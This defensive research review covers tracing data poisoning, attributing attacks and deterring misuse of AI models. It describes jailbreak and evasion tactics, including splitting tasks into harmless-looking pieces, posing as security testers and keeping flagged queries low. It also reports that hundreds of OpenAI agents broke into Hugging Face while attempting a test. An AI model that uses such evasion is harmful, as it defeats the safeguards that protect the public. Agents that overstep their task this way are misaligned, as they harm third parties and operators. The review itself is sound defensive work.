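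These averages also include many attacks that fooled only the attacker's own copy, which a seller would have no reason to trace. With one attack program, 892 of 1,000 images were of this kind, and the method traced all of them correctly. The other 108 images also fooled other copies, so they could harm other buyers. The method identified the source of only 81 of these (75%) and would have led the seller to accuse the wrong buyer for the rest. With a different attack program, it correctly traced 94% of the images that fooled other copies.

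Buyers can also work together. When Fang and colleagues built attacks using two copies at once, tracing accuracy fell from 98% to 50%. Giving each copy a different main classifier as well as a different tracer raised accuracy to 97.5%. That test covered two cooperating buyers and one type of attack. *Adaptive Attractors* (2023) studies defences against this kind of cooperation.

The number of buyers is another limit. In one test, accuracy stayed above 96% with ten copies but fell as copies were added. For a classifier with ten labels, the basic design allows only 90 distinct copies, though Fang and colleagues suggest a way to produce more. *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* (Cheng, Min and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different design that marks each copy with a random mask.

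### Removing the poison

An operator that finds poisoned data has to remove its source, repair the model and check the result. Deleting the flagged records isn't enough if a dishonest supplier or a hacked server can add more. If the poison is in a document collection that a chatbot searches, removing the poisoned documents and blocking their source completes the repair, because the chatbot searches the collection again for each question. But a model trained on poisoned data keeps what it learned from it until the operator changes the model's weights.

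The most dependable repair is to train a new model on the cleaned data, though some poison may remain. In the CIFAR-10 example, the 55 missed images would make up about 0.1% of the new training set. Rose and colleagues note that some attacks need to poison less than 1% of the data. The operator should therefore test the new model on the original failing input and, if the trigger is known, on other inputs that contain it.

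Unlearning methods are quicker than retraining because they adjust the existing model to remove the influence of certain records. Shan and colleagues provide some evidence that this can undo an attack. In one CIFAR-10 test, unlearning a poisoned cluster reduced the model's confidence in the wrong answer from about 91% to 0.1%. But they used unlearning to identify poison, not to repair a model for further use, and their test for whether a cluster is innocent doesn't take into account the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. A large drop in confidence doesn't show that the model is as clean as one never trained on the poison.

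There is also reason to expect quick unlearning to do worse than retraining, because it teaches the model to be uncertain about the poisoned records, which may leave other effects of the poison in place. Rose and colleagues found that attackers can exploit the difference. Unlearning methods with mathematical guarantees require much more computation and get worse quickly as the number of records to forget increases. An operator could reasonably use quick unlearning as a stopgap, but should still retrain the model if a remaining weakness would have serious consequences.

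Jia and colleagues describe another option for federated learning, an existing method called FedRecover. Once the operator knows which participants were malicious, FedRecover can restore a clean model without training from scratch, but it depends on the operator having identified them correctly.

Poison Forensics looks only for the records behind the failure under investigation, so finding no poison behind one failure doesn't prove that the model is free of it. If two attackers have poisoned the same model independently, tracing one attack leaves the other in place until it causes a failure too.

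### Missing records and false accusations

To trace a poisoned record to its source, the operator needs a reliable history of who supplied it and who could have changed it. Without that history, the operator can delete the record but can't block its source. If an attacker can edit the history, the operator may block the wrong supplier.

Even very precise tracing can point to innocent people when there are many contributors. In the CIFAR-10 example, the software wrongly flags about 25 images. Suppose ten suppliers each provided 5,000 images and one supplied all the poison. The guilty supplier would have 4,945 flagged images and the others about three each, so the source would be clear. If 1,000 people had each provided 50 images, the 25 wrongly flagged images could come from 25 different innocent people. A single flagged image should therefore not be enough to accuse anyone.

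Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could also design a failure that their software would trace to an innocent data supplier. They didn't test how often this would succeed, but it would be harder than an ordinary attack and require access to the training data. They recommend that a person confirm the result before the operator takes any lasting action.

The operator can pause a supplier's deliveries or suspend a participant while investigating. This harms an innocent party much less than a public accusation would, and it stops more poisoned material from arriving. Even a correct trace may lead only to a hacked account or a stolen device whose owner had no part in the attack.

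## Identifying the attackers and acting against them

An operator can delete a poisoned record or filter out a jailbreak without knowing who was behind it. To stop the same people from trying again, the operator needs attribution, which means identifying the person, group or system responsible for the attack. Attribution is usually harder than technical traceback, which traces an attack only to a record, a document or a copy of a model, because attackers can lie about who they are.

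### From related requests to a sponsor

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that attribution is a matter of degree. Investigators start with technical questions, such as how an intruder got in, and work towards political ones, such as who ordered the intrusion and why. They tend to become less certain as they go, because a log can show how someone broke in but rarely shows the motive.

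For a company that runs an AI model, this reasoning separates four claims, each harder to establish than the one above it:

| Claim | Typical evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| These requests belong together | Near-identical prompts, one narrow subject, coordinated timing | Attackers mix in unrelated requests, and honest customers may use the same popular template |
| These accounts share an operator | The same payment method, network address or server | A reseller's customers may have all of these in common |
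| This group is the operator | Account details that match a real person, reused usernames, careless mistakes | Attackers can steal or invent the details |
| This state or company directed it | Choice of targets, working hours, language, outside intelligence | Attackers can fake hours and language, and an employee may have acted alone |

Working hours and language are weak evidence by themselves. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that the hackers' servers were active during Shanghai office hours, with a break at lunchtime. Investigators at the security company Kaspersky found Spanish slang in a spying program called Careto and suspected that a native speaker had written it. Rid and Buchanan point out that a careful attacker could fake either clue.

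Attackers can reveal their identities through mistakes. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, used one username both to advertise the site and to ask for technical help, and one of those posts included an email address with his real name. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced a hacker's username to a man, then used the man's photographs to link him to a building in Shanghai that housed a Chinese military unit.

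Doubts accumulate when each claim depends on the one before it. Suppose investigators are 90% sure that the requests belong together, and 90% sure of each of the three later claims if the earlier ones are true. They should be only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% sure which state was responsible. Evidence from an independent source can raise that figure. After hackers broke into US government networks in the late 1990s, investigators combined computer records with intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspect buildings before they blamed the Russian government. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states have enough sources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. An AI developer can see its own users' requests in great detail but often has little other evidence.

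### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, for 80% to 90% of the work. They claimed to work for legitimate security companies and split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. They broke into a handful of their targets.

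Anthropic says with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, and calls the group GTG-1002. Such labels let investigators track a group even when they don't know who its members are. An index entry for Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse lists 37 such labels.

The published evidence is much stronger for the existence of the campaign than for the identity of its sponsor. Anthropic describes each phase of the attack, the division of work between people and software, and a rate of requests that no human team could match. A day after publication, it corrected the rate from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. But it doesn't say why it blames the Chinese state, and it publishes no network addresses, file signatures or other technical indicators that outsiders could compare with their own records. By contrast,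 the 2014 US indictment identified five officers and six victim organisations, although it too contained little forensic evidence.

The details Anthropic did publish don't settle who was responsible. The choice of targets suggests espionage, but more than one state would want that information. The operators relied mostly on open-source security tools, and Rid and Buchanan note that investigators can learn little from widely used code about who is using it. Automation may also weaken the evidence from the operators' working hours. An agent can work through the night, so only the moments when a person stepped in, perhaps four to six times per target, would still follow office hours.

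Anthropic may have evidence that it can't publish without helping the attackers or exposing a source. It also worked with government authorities, who may have had their own intelligence. But outsiders still have to take the link to China largely on trust.

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where appropriate, and informed the authorities and other companies. Banning each account on discovery limits the harm, but it also warns the operators during the investigation. Anthropic later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on earlier detection. It doesn't report what the group did after the bans, and the group may have moved to another company's model.

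### Copying Claude through false accounts

Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of doing it with Claude without permission. Claude may work as intended throughout, so this isn't an evasion attack or a jailbreak, but the operator still has to work out which accounts belong together and who controls them.

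Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of only about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The pattern became visible when Anthropic compared accounts and found hundreds of them sending variations of the same prompts. It says that it attributed all three campaigns with high confidence:

| Company | Exchanges | Main evidence that Anthropic describes |
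|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, the servers involved, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Metadata here means information attached to a request, other than its text. Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. This account is better than Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 because readers can judge what kind of evidence it relied on. But Anthropic did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check the matches.

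The companies reached Claude through services that resell access, so a shared payment method might identify the reseller instead of its customer. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. The metadata pointing to staff makes such a mistake less likely, but it doesn't prove that their employer ordered the copying. An unauthorised project seems very unlikely at MiniMax, given the scale of its copying. It is easier to imagine at DeepSeek, which accounted for about 1% of the exchanges, though the coordination between accounts suggests that this wasn't one curious employee acting alone.

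Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the case to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar allegation about DeepSeek employees to a US congressional committee. That gives Anthropic's claim some support, though OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek.

Bans did little to stop the resellers, who replaced each banned account with a new one. MiniMax also adapted quickly during its campaign, redirecting nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic responded with tools to detect coordinated accounts and stricter checks on the education, security research and start-up programmes that fraudsters most often exploited. It also shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for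 training other models.

### Attribution when the attacker is software

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network, which staff linked to a cybersecurity test of its own models. On 20 July, they examined files that the agents had left in an account on another company's storage service. Among the files were login credentials for Hugging Face, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. The two companies then found that their records matched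 in three ways:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in.
- The network name of an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- The same outside storage account appeared in both investigations.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies the reply about the cancelled credentials as the moment OpenAI realised it was looking at the same incident. Each match would be weaker alone, because several attackers can hold the same stolen credentials and someone can forge a server name. The storage account belonged to a user whose password had leaked, so its registered owner was the wrong suspect. Together, the three matches are hard to explain unless OpenAI's agents were responsible, and OpenAI could check them against its own logs.

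OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible. The requests came from its agents, but OpenAI says that nobody told them to attack Hugging Face and that they were trying to solve the test. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent. With human attackers, investigators would normally look for whoever gave the order, but here they had to work out which models took part, why, and which company was running them.

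A company's confession is usually more credible than its accusation against a competitor, because it has little reason to take the blame for someone else's attack. But the company may still understate its part, so OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to the METR summary reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the investigators found roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, where earlier accounts had suggested one or two.

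OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Records from Hugging Face, the victim, offer a partial check. The company recovered about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026).

### What each response requires

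A defender can choose among responses that need different amounts of knowledge:

| Response | What the defender needs to know | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Which requests come from the same account or source | Attackers spread requests over more accounts |
| Account ban | Which accounts are attacking | Attackers open or buy new ones |
| Identity check | Nothing about a particular attacker | Attackers can use false or borrowed identities |
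| Warning to victims and other companies | The targets and the method | The recipients have to act on it |
| Legal action | For a prosecution, a person or organisation and evidence that will stand up in court | It is slow, and suspects may be abroad |
| Public naming | The group, and often its sponsor | The group may move or retaliate |

A rate limit works best against an attacker who has few accounts. If a company allowed each account 50 requests a day, a reseller with 20,000 accounts could still send a million a day. The company would have to link the accounts before it could apply a single limit to all of them.

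Warnings protect targets with the least need to identify the attacker. Anthropic could tell GTG-1002's targets that someone was trying to break in, and the warning would have been just as useful if Anthropic had blamed the wrong country. Police can also begin an investigation without a suspect, as in the Hugging Face case.

Public exposure has had mixed results against hacking groups. The operators of Careto took their system down within an hour of Kaspersky's report. After the security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese military hacking unit in 2013, the unit's activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level for almost 160 days. Mandiant's websites then came under prolonged attack from China. Another group, NetTraveler, moved its servers to Hong Kong and carried on.

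Defenders who are unsure who is behind an attack can still disrupt it by publishing its method. Kaspersky described two other operations in 2013, MiniDuke and Icefog, without identifying a suspect or even a country, and both disappeared. These cases don't show that the attackers gave up, however, since an operation that disappears may come back with different tools.

### How bans slow an attacker down

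A ban is useful even if the attacker can return, as long as returning takes time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could measure this. Its example is a novice with less than $30,000 who wants an AI model's help over several weeks to cause large-scale harm.

Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests. If the developer banned them whenever it caught them, they would spend much of the test opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore let testers keep their accounts in the main evaluation, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, which determines the size of the penalty. Experts then adjust for illegal methods that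 testers can't use, such as buying a stolen identity.

The results feed into an equation:

*p*_post(*r* ÷ *Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r* ÷ *Q*)

*r* is the number of harmful requests the attacker gets answered, and *Q* is the number they would make per day without safeguards. *E*(*r*) is the extra time they spend evading safeguards, including time lost to bans. The terms *p*_pre and *p*_post are the attacker's chances of success after a given time without and with safeguards, respectively. Under the equation, an attacker facing safeguards makes the same progress but reaches each point *E*(*r*) days later. Safeguards lower the risk because some attackers give up before then.

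Consider an example with invented numbers. An attacker needs answers to 60 requests and would make two a day, so the project takes 30 days without safeguards. Finding jailbreaks adds 20 days. The operator also bans the attacker five times, and each new verified account takes four days to obtain:

60 ÷ 2 + 20 + (5 × 4) = 70 days

Suppose 20 people a year attempt the project. Eight would spend the 50 days it takes without bans, but only five would spend the 70 days it takes with them. If only those who finish can succeed, and each has a 10% chance, the bans reduce the expected number of successful attacks from 0.8 to 0.5 a year. If a new account took one hour to get, the five bans would add only five hours, and almost all of the eight would still finish. Most of the protection therefore comes from the identity check that slows down getting a replacement account.

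A ban may also hinder attackers more than the equation reflects. In the example that Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. An attacker who returns after four days may therefore need a new jailbreak as well as a new account, but the time penalty in the test covers only the account.

However, the delay disappears if an attacker has spare accounts ready. The resellers in the distillation campaigns could prepare thousands in advance, so losing one barely delayed them. The model also assumes that attackers need many answers over days or weeks, and Clymer and colleagues leave faster threats as an open problem. They call their approach a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The model is still useful for comparing safeguards, because a developer can measure how long its own identity checks delay a skilled tester.

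### The harm done by mistakes

Detectors are especially likely to flag security researchers by mistake because their work resembles an attack. GTG-1002's operators claimed to be security testers, so a developer that learns from the case may become more suspicious of real ones. A developer that bans a researcher also loses someone who might have reported the next jailbreak.

Stronger identity checks make a wrongful ban more serious, because an honest person whose real name is on a ban list can't easily open another account, while a criminal with stolen identities can. The checks also don't stop every impostor, as the case of the man accused of fooling ID.me with wigs illustrates. In the scheme that Clymer and colleagues describe, the operator first suspends an account temporarily, then warns the user, and bans them only if the suspicious requests continue. A person reviews the most serious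 cases before the operator reports anyone to the authorities. These steps give honest users a chance to explain but also give attackers more time.

Attribution also intrudes on people's privacy. To link accounts, a company has to keep and compare payment details, network addresses and patterns of use. Anthropic used such records to identify specific researchers behind false accounts. The same methods could expose a dissident or journalist who hides their name for good reason. If companies share lists of suspects, one company's error can also lock an innocent person out of several services. Sharing prompts and attack patterns carries less of this risk than sharing names.

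A false public accusation can do the most damage. Investigators may be biased towards blaming a party they already distrust. Rid and Buchanan give the hypothetical example of Saudi investigators who trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran directed the activists. Names on computer systems can also mislead investigators. On 30 July, according to Dubach, Hugging Face had to correct its statements about outside parties to the July attack. The maintainers of ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking, had played no part in OpenAI's use of it. An unknown party had set up one of the outside systems involved and labelled it "CyberGym".

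Rid and Buchanan recommend that investigators state how likely they think each conclusion is and admit what they don't know. A company could say, for instance, that it is almost certain that one operator runs a set of accounts but only moderately confident about which state is behind it. Other investigators could then challenge the second claim without casting doubt on the first, and the company could correct a mistake about the state without withdrawing its warning about the accounts.

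## How the risk of detection changes attackers' choices

Once defenders detect an attack, a new filter can make it useless, and the operator can close the accounts that sent it. States that attack each other also risk retaliation. Attackers who expect these responses consider them when deciding whether to attack, when to act, and which methods to use.

### Using an attack now or saving it

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model someone who holds a secret way into a target's computers and decides in each period, such as a year, whether to use it. The model has six quantities:

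- The stakes, *s*, are what the attacker would gain by using the attack in this period. The attacker knows the current stakes but knows only how likely various future stakes are.
- The discount, *w*, is the value today of one unit of gain in the next period.
- Stealth, *S*, is the probability that the attack will still work next period if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence, *P*, is the probability that it will still work next period if the attacker keeps it.
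- *V* is the value of holding the attack, before the attacker learns the period's stakes.
- The threshold, *T*, is the lowest stakes at which the attacker should use it.

An attacker who uses the attack gains *s* now and has a chance *S* of holding it next period, which is worth *s* + *wSV* in total. Waiting is worth *wPV*. The attacker should therefore attack when *s* + *wSV* ≥ *wPV*, or:

*s* ≥ *T* = *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

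The threshold equals the extra risk of losing the attack by using it, multiplied by what the attack would have been worth next period.

To find *V*, suppose the stakes are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The attacker uses the attack with probability 1 − *T*, and the average stakes on those occasions are (1 + *T*) ÷ 2. This gives:

*V* = (1 − *T*) × [(1 + *T*) ÷ 2 + *wSV*] + *T* × *wPV*

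Since *wPV* = *wSV* + *T*, the equation simplifies to *V* = (1 + *T*²) ÷ [2(1 − *wS*)]. Solving it together with the formula for *T*, with *w* at 0.9, gives these results:

| Situation | *P* | *S* | *T* | *V* | Average stakes when used | Expected uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow response | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 1.83 | 0.58 | 4.6 |
| Fast response | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 1.3 |
| Fast response, and the defender also hunts for flaws | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 1.1 |

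A faster response cuts the value of the attack by more than half. It also makes the attacker wait for larger stakes, so the defender sees fewer attacks, but each does more damage on average. If the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss, the defender is still much better off. But a quiet period becomes weaker evidence of safety. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate.

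The third row adds a search that finds and fixes a third of all usable attacks each period, whether or not anyone has used them. This lowers persistence as well as stealth. Attackers then have less reason to wait, because they may lose the attack even if they don't use it, and the threshold falls to 0.23. Finding flaws in advance therefore discourages the patience that quick responses encourage, though both make the attack less valuable.

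Waiting is also more worthwhile when a few opportunities have much higher stakes than the rest. In one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples, a die roll determines the stakes, *P* is 0.8 and *S* is 0.1. The best policy is to attack on a roll of 3 or more, which happens in two-thirds of periods. If the six possible stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, their formula gives a threshold of 16, so the attacker acts in only a third of periods.

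An attacker gains nothing by waiting if the stakes never change. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals who profit from stolen credit cards, who should use an attack as soon as they can and for as long as they can. A fraudster with a jailbreak is probably in the same position, but someone planning to disrupt an election or a military operation has more reason to save a jailbreak for that event.

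### Rivals, replacements and uncertain estimates

The model has one attacker, but several people may hold the same attack. Axelrod and Iliev leave a full treatment of this to future work, though they consider the market for undisclosed software flaws. They argue that more searching makes someone else more likely to find a given flaw and sell it to the target. This lowers persistence, so holders use their attacks sooner.

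Suppose that, in the fast-response case, two attackers hold the same attack, and it survives a period with probability 0.9 if neither uses it, 0.3 if one does and 0.1 if both do. If their stakes are independent and both choose the same best threshold, *T* falls from 0.44 to 0.13. The attack is worth 0.57 to each attacker, compared with 0.82 to a single attacker. Together they gain 1.15, so the defender loses more, and sooner, than it would to one attacker.

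Replacements have a similar effect. If the attacker can get an equally good attack for a price *R*, losing the old one costs at most *R*, so the threshold can't exceed *w*(*P* − *S*)*R*. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $58, so attackers probably have little reason to save one. They are more likely to save a jailbreak for a well-guarded model, where a replacement could take weeks of skilled work.

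Attackers also have to estimate stealth and persistence, with little evidence to go on. For stealth, Axelrod and Iliev cite Bilge and Dumitras's finding that attacks on undisclosed flaws lasted 312 days on average. For persistence, they cite a finding that others independently rediscovered only about 3% to 5% of the flaws found in two web browsers over three years. If rediscovery were the only risk, this would put persistence at 98% or more a year.

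Both figures come from ordinary software, and jailbreaks may behave differently. A developer can replace a hosted model within months and break a jailbreak that nobody has used, which would lower persistence. A year is also a long time for an operator that can deploy a new filter in days.

### How well the timing model fits real attacks

Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to four cases. The first is Stuxnet, a program that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. It relied on four undisclosed flaws. If each had a 90% chance of lasting a year and the program needed them all, its persistence would have been only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%. Its designers also made it stealthy by having it hide its changes to the centrifuges' speed, and it went undetected for 17 months. Low persistence, high stealth and high stakes all favour early use, and Stuxnet was used early.

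The second case is an Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. It spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Under the model, an attacker should save an attack with such low stealth unless the stakes are high. Axelrod and Iliev presume the stakes were high, because Iran wanted to show that it would respond after Stuxnet.

Chinese industrial espionage is harder to explain, because targets often discovered it and the stakes were ordinary. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that the spies may have expected their methods to stop working soon anyway, or expected some victims not to notice for years.

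The fourth case contradicts the model and doesn't involve computers. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, and China stopped exporting rare earths, materials needed to make electronics. China supplied 97% of the world's rare earth exports, and its dominance would probably have lasted for years if it hadn't cut them off. Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again. Under the model, China should have saved the threat for a more important dispute.

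These cases show how to apply the model but don't test it well. Nobody measured stealth, persistence or stakes before the attacks. In the Aramco and espionage cases, Axelrod and Iliev partly infer the attackers' estimates from what the attackers did, a method that could explain almost any timing.

Broader data on software attacks fit one part of the model better. Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks multiply after a flaw becomes public, as the model predicts when persistence drops sharply. Once a patch is on its way and many people know about the flaw, attackers gain nothing by waiting. Attacks could also increase simply because more people learn how to exploit the flaw.

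Criminals who attack large numbers of computers behave differently. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, which draws on two million attack signatures, describes bursts of activity followed by long periods in which attackers do very little. In its model, income from an existing attack falls as owners install patches, but the attacker keeps using it until a new one is worth the work of building. This fits the case of constant stakes. The lulls occur because new attacks take effort, so a lull in new attacks doesn't necessarily show that someone is saving them.

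### When each flagged query has a price

The timing model treats stealth as fixed, but attackers can often choose a stealthier method. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, studied this choice for evasion attacks on image classifiers. An attacker who can see only the classifier's decisions has to send it many altered images. Earlier research measured the cost of such attacks by the total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues add a charge for each query that the classifier flags as forbidden content:

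cost = (all queries × *c*₀) + (flagged queries × *c*_flagged)

Here *c*₀ is the cost of sending any query, and *c*_flagged is the extra cost if the query is flagged, such as the risk of losing an account. Existing attacks had a high cost by this measure because between 50% and 84% of their queries were flagged in a test on ImageNet.

The researchers then designed versions that set off fewer flags, and tried one on a commercial detector of sexual images with 200 pictures. The median results were:

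| | Existing attack | Stealthier version |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | 225 | 311 |
| Flagged queries | 172 | 79 |
| Accounts needed, at seven flags each | 25 | 12 |

The stealthier version takes 86 more queries but avoids 93 flags, so it costs less overall whenever a flag adds more than 0.92 times the cost of an ordinary query (86 ÷ 93). On a service that bans people, a flag almost certainly would. At the illustrative four days per verified account used earlier, the attacker would spend 48 days getting accounts instead of 100.

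The number of accounts was calculated rather than observed, because the commercial detector charged the same for every query and didn't ban anyone. The limit of seven comes from Meta, which blocked users from posting for a day after seven violations. Facebook also let users upload 1,000 photographs to an album. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from rules like these that a flagged query hurts an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

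Stealth required far more extra queries for attacks that limit the total change to an image than for attacks that limit the largest change to any part of it. The stealthiest of the first kind reduced flags by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but needed 350 to 1,400 times as many queries as the original attack. On ImageNet, the original made 1,752 queries, and 953 were flagged. The stealthier version avoided about 340 of those flags but made roughly 1.1 million more queries, or 3,300 for each flag avoided. This is within the estimated range, so it might or might not be worthwhile. A limit on the total number of queries would probably stop the attack first.

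*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises these earlier stealthy attacks for ignoring how many ordinary queries they use, and proposes attacks that account for both flagged and ordinary queries. An operator therefore can't rely only on penalties for flagged queries, because if those penalties are heavy and other queries carry almost none, attackers will send more of the others. A stateful detector makes those queries riskier too, but Debenedetti and colleagues did not test their attacks against one. Images prepared on another model need no test queries, but they succeed less often.

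### Evidence from language models

Comparable measurements for language models are scarcer. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) notes that an attacker learns only whether Anthropic's classifiers flagged a query, and that 3,700 hours of testing produced just one universal jailbreak. When flags are the only feedback, an operator can count an attacker's failed attempts against their account.

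Researchers have begun to include effort in their measures of success. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives a successful jailbreak a lower score if it needed more steps, with a penalty that grows with the square of the number of steps. The measure doesn't distinguish flagged queries from others, so two attacks can score the same even if the attacker would have lost far more accounts in one of them. Clymer and colleagues' safety case is closer to Debenedetti's approach because it includes the time lost to bans.

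Attackers may also get worse answers when they try to avoid detection. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) says that stronger safeguards have forced attackers to use more complex jailbreaks, which can distract the model from the task. It tested 28 jailbreaks on five models and five sets of questions. On four of the five sets, more capable models lost less accuracy. An automated attack that can produce universal jailbreaks against deployed safeguards caused no meaningful loss.

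This suggests that attackers are sacrificing less answer quality to evade detection. They once had to choose between an obvious jailbreak with good answers and a disguised one with poor answers, but may soon be able to get good answers from a disguised jailbreak. Replacing accounts isn't getting easier in the same way, since it depends more on the operator's identity checks than on the model.

These experiments show which methods would best suit an attacker who is penalized for each flag, but not how many real attackers choose their methods this way. The campaigns to copy Claude are consistent with attackers trying to avoid detection, because the resellers mixed the copying requests with other customers' requests.

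### Contests over who is in control

An attacker may also want to keep control of a resource, such as a password or a server, without the owner noticing. *FLIPIT* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game in which an attacker and a defender can each make a move to take control at any moment. Neither knows who has control until they move. Each tries to hold the resource for as long as possible while making few moves, because each move counts against the player who makes it.

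If the defender resets a password every *d* days and the attacker steals it at a random time, the attacker keeps control for *d* ÷ 2 days on average. Suppose a theft is worthwhile to the attacker only if it gives more than 10 days of control on average. The defender can then deter theft by resetting the password more often than every 20 days. But an attacker who knows the schedule can steal the password just after each reset and keep control for nearly *d* days, so the defender would have to reset it at least every 10 days. Resetting at random intervals removes this advantage.

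Van Dijk and colleagues conclude from a game model that frequent resets can make an attacker give up, provided a reset costs the defender much less than an attack costs the attacker. Monitoring also helps, because it shows the defender when a reset is needed. An AI company could use this reasoning to decide how often to replace access keys or restore a document store from a clean copy. The game doesn't apply to stolen model weights, because the owner can't take them back.

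### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

The attackers in these models lose their tools or their access, but nobody punishes them. If using the attack also brings an expected penalty of *c*, the threshold in the timing model rises, and the attacker should wait until *s* ≥ *c* + *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*. The expected penalty depends on whether the defender can tell who was responsible.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, study a defender with several possible attackers. At most one of them has an opportunity to attack at a time. The defender then sees evidence that may be missing or misleading, and decides whom to punish, if anyone. Two rules determine what happens:

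- Attackers act when their gain is greater than the amount by which attacking raises their chance of punishment. Gains are measured relative to the cost of being punished, which is set at 1.
- The defender gains *y* by punishing a guilty party and loses 1 − *y* by punishing an innocent one. It therefore punishes a suspect only if the probability of guilt is above 1 − *y*.

When one attacker becomes more active, the defender suspects it more, and the others less, of any new incident. The others then face less risk of punishment, so they attack more too. A defender that concentrates on its most active enemy can therefore encourage the others to attack.

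In this model, better detection always strengthens deterrence if it doesn't change how well the defender can identify attackers, or if the defender correctly identifies the source of every newly detected attack. But better detection can backfire if the new evidence points to the wrong party. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with two potential attackers, A and B. In each period, it is equally likely that A can attack, that B can attack, or that neither can. The defender punishes a party only if it is more than 75% sure that party attacked.

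At first, the defender misses a third of all attacks. The rest leave one of two clues:

| | No clue | First clue | Second clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's attacks, before | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| A's attacks, after detection improves | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B's attacks, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A gains 1 from an attack on 80% of opportunities and 0.5 on the rest. B gains 1 on half of its opportunities and 0.25 on the other half. Before detection improves, A is 76% likely to be guilty after the first clue, and the second clue proves that B is guilty. The defender therefore punishes A after the first clue and B after the second, so A faces a 2/3 chance of punishment and B a 1/3 chance. Each attacks only when it would gain 1.

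Now the defender starts to detect the attacks by A that it used to miss, but they leave the clue that used to identify B. Deterrence then fails in stages:

1. After the second clue, the probability that B is guilty falls from 100% to 38%, so the defender stops punishing B.
2. B has nothing to fear and attacks at every opportunity.
3. More of the first clues now come from B. The probability that A is guilty after a first clue falls from 76% to 62%, so the defender stops punishing A.
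4. A also attacks at every opportunity.

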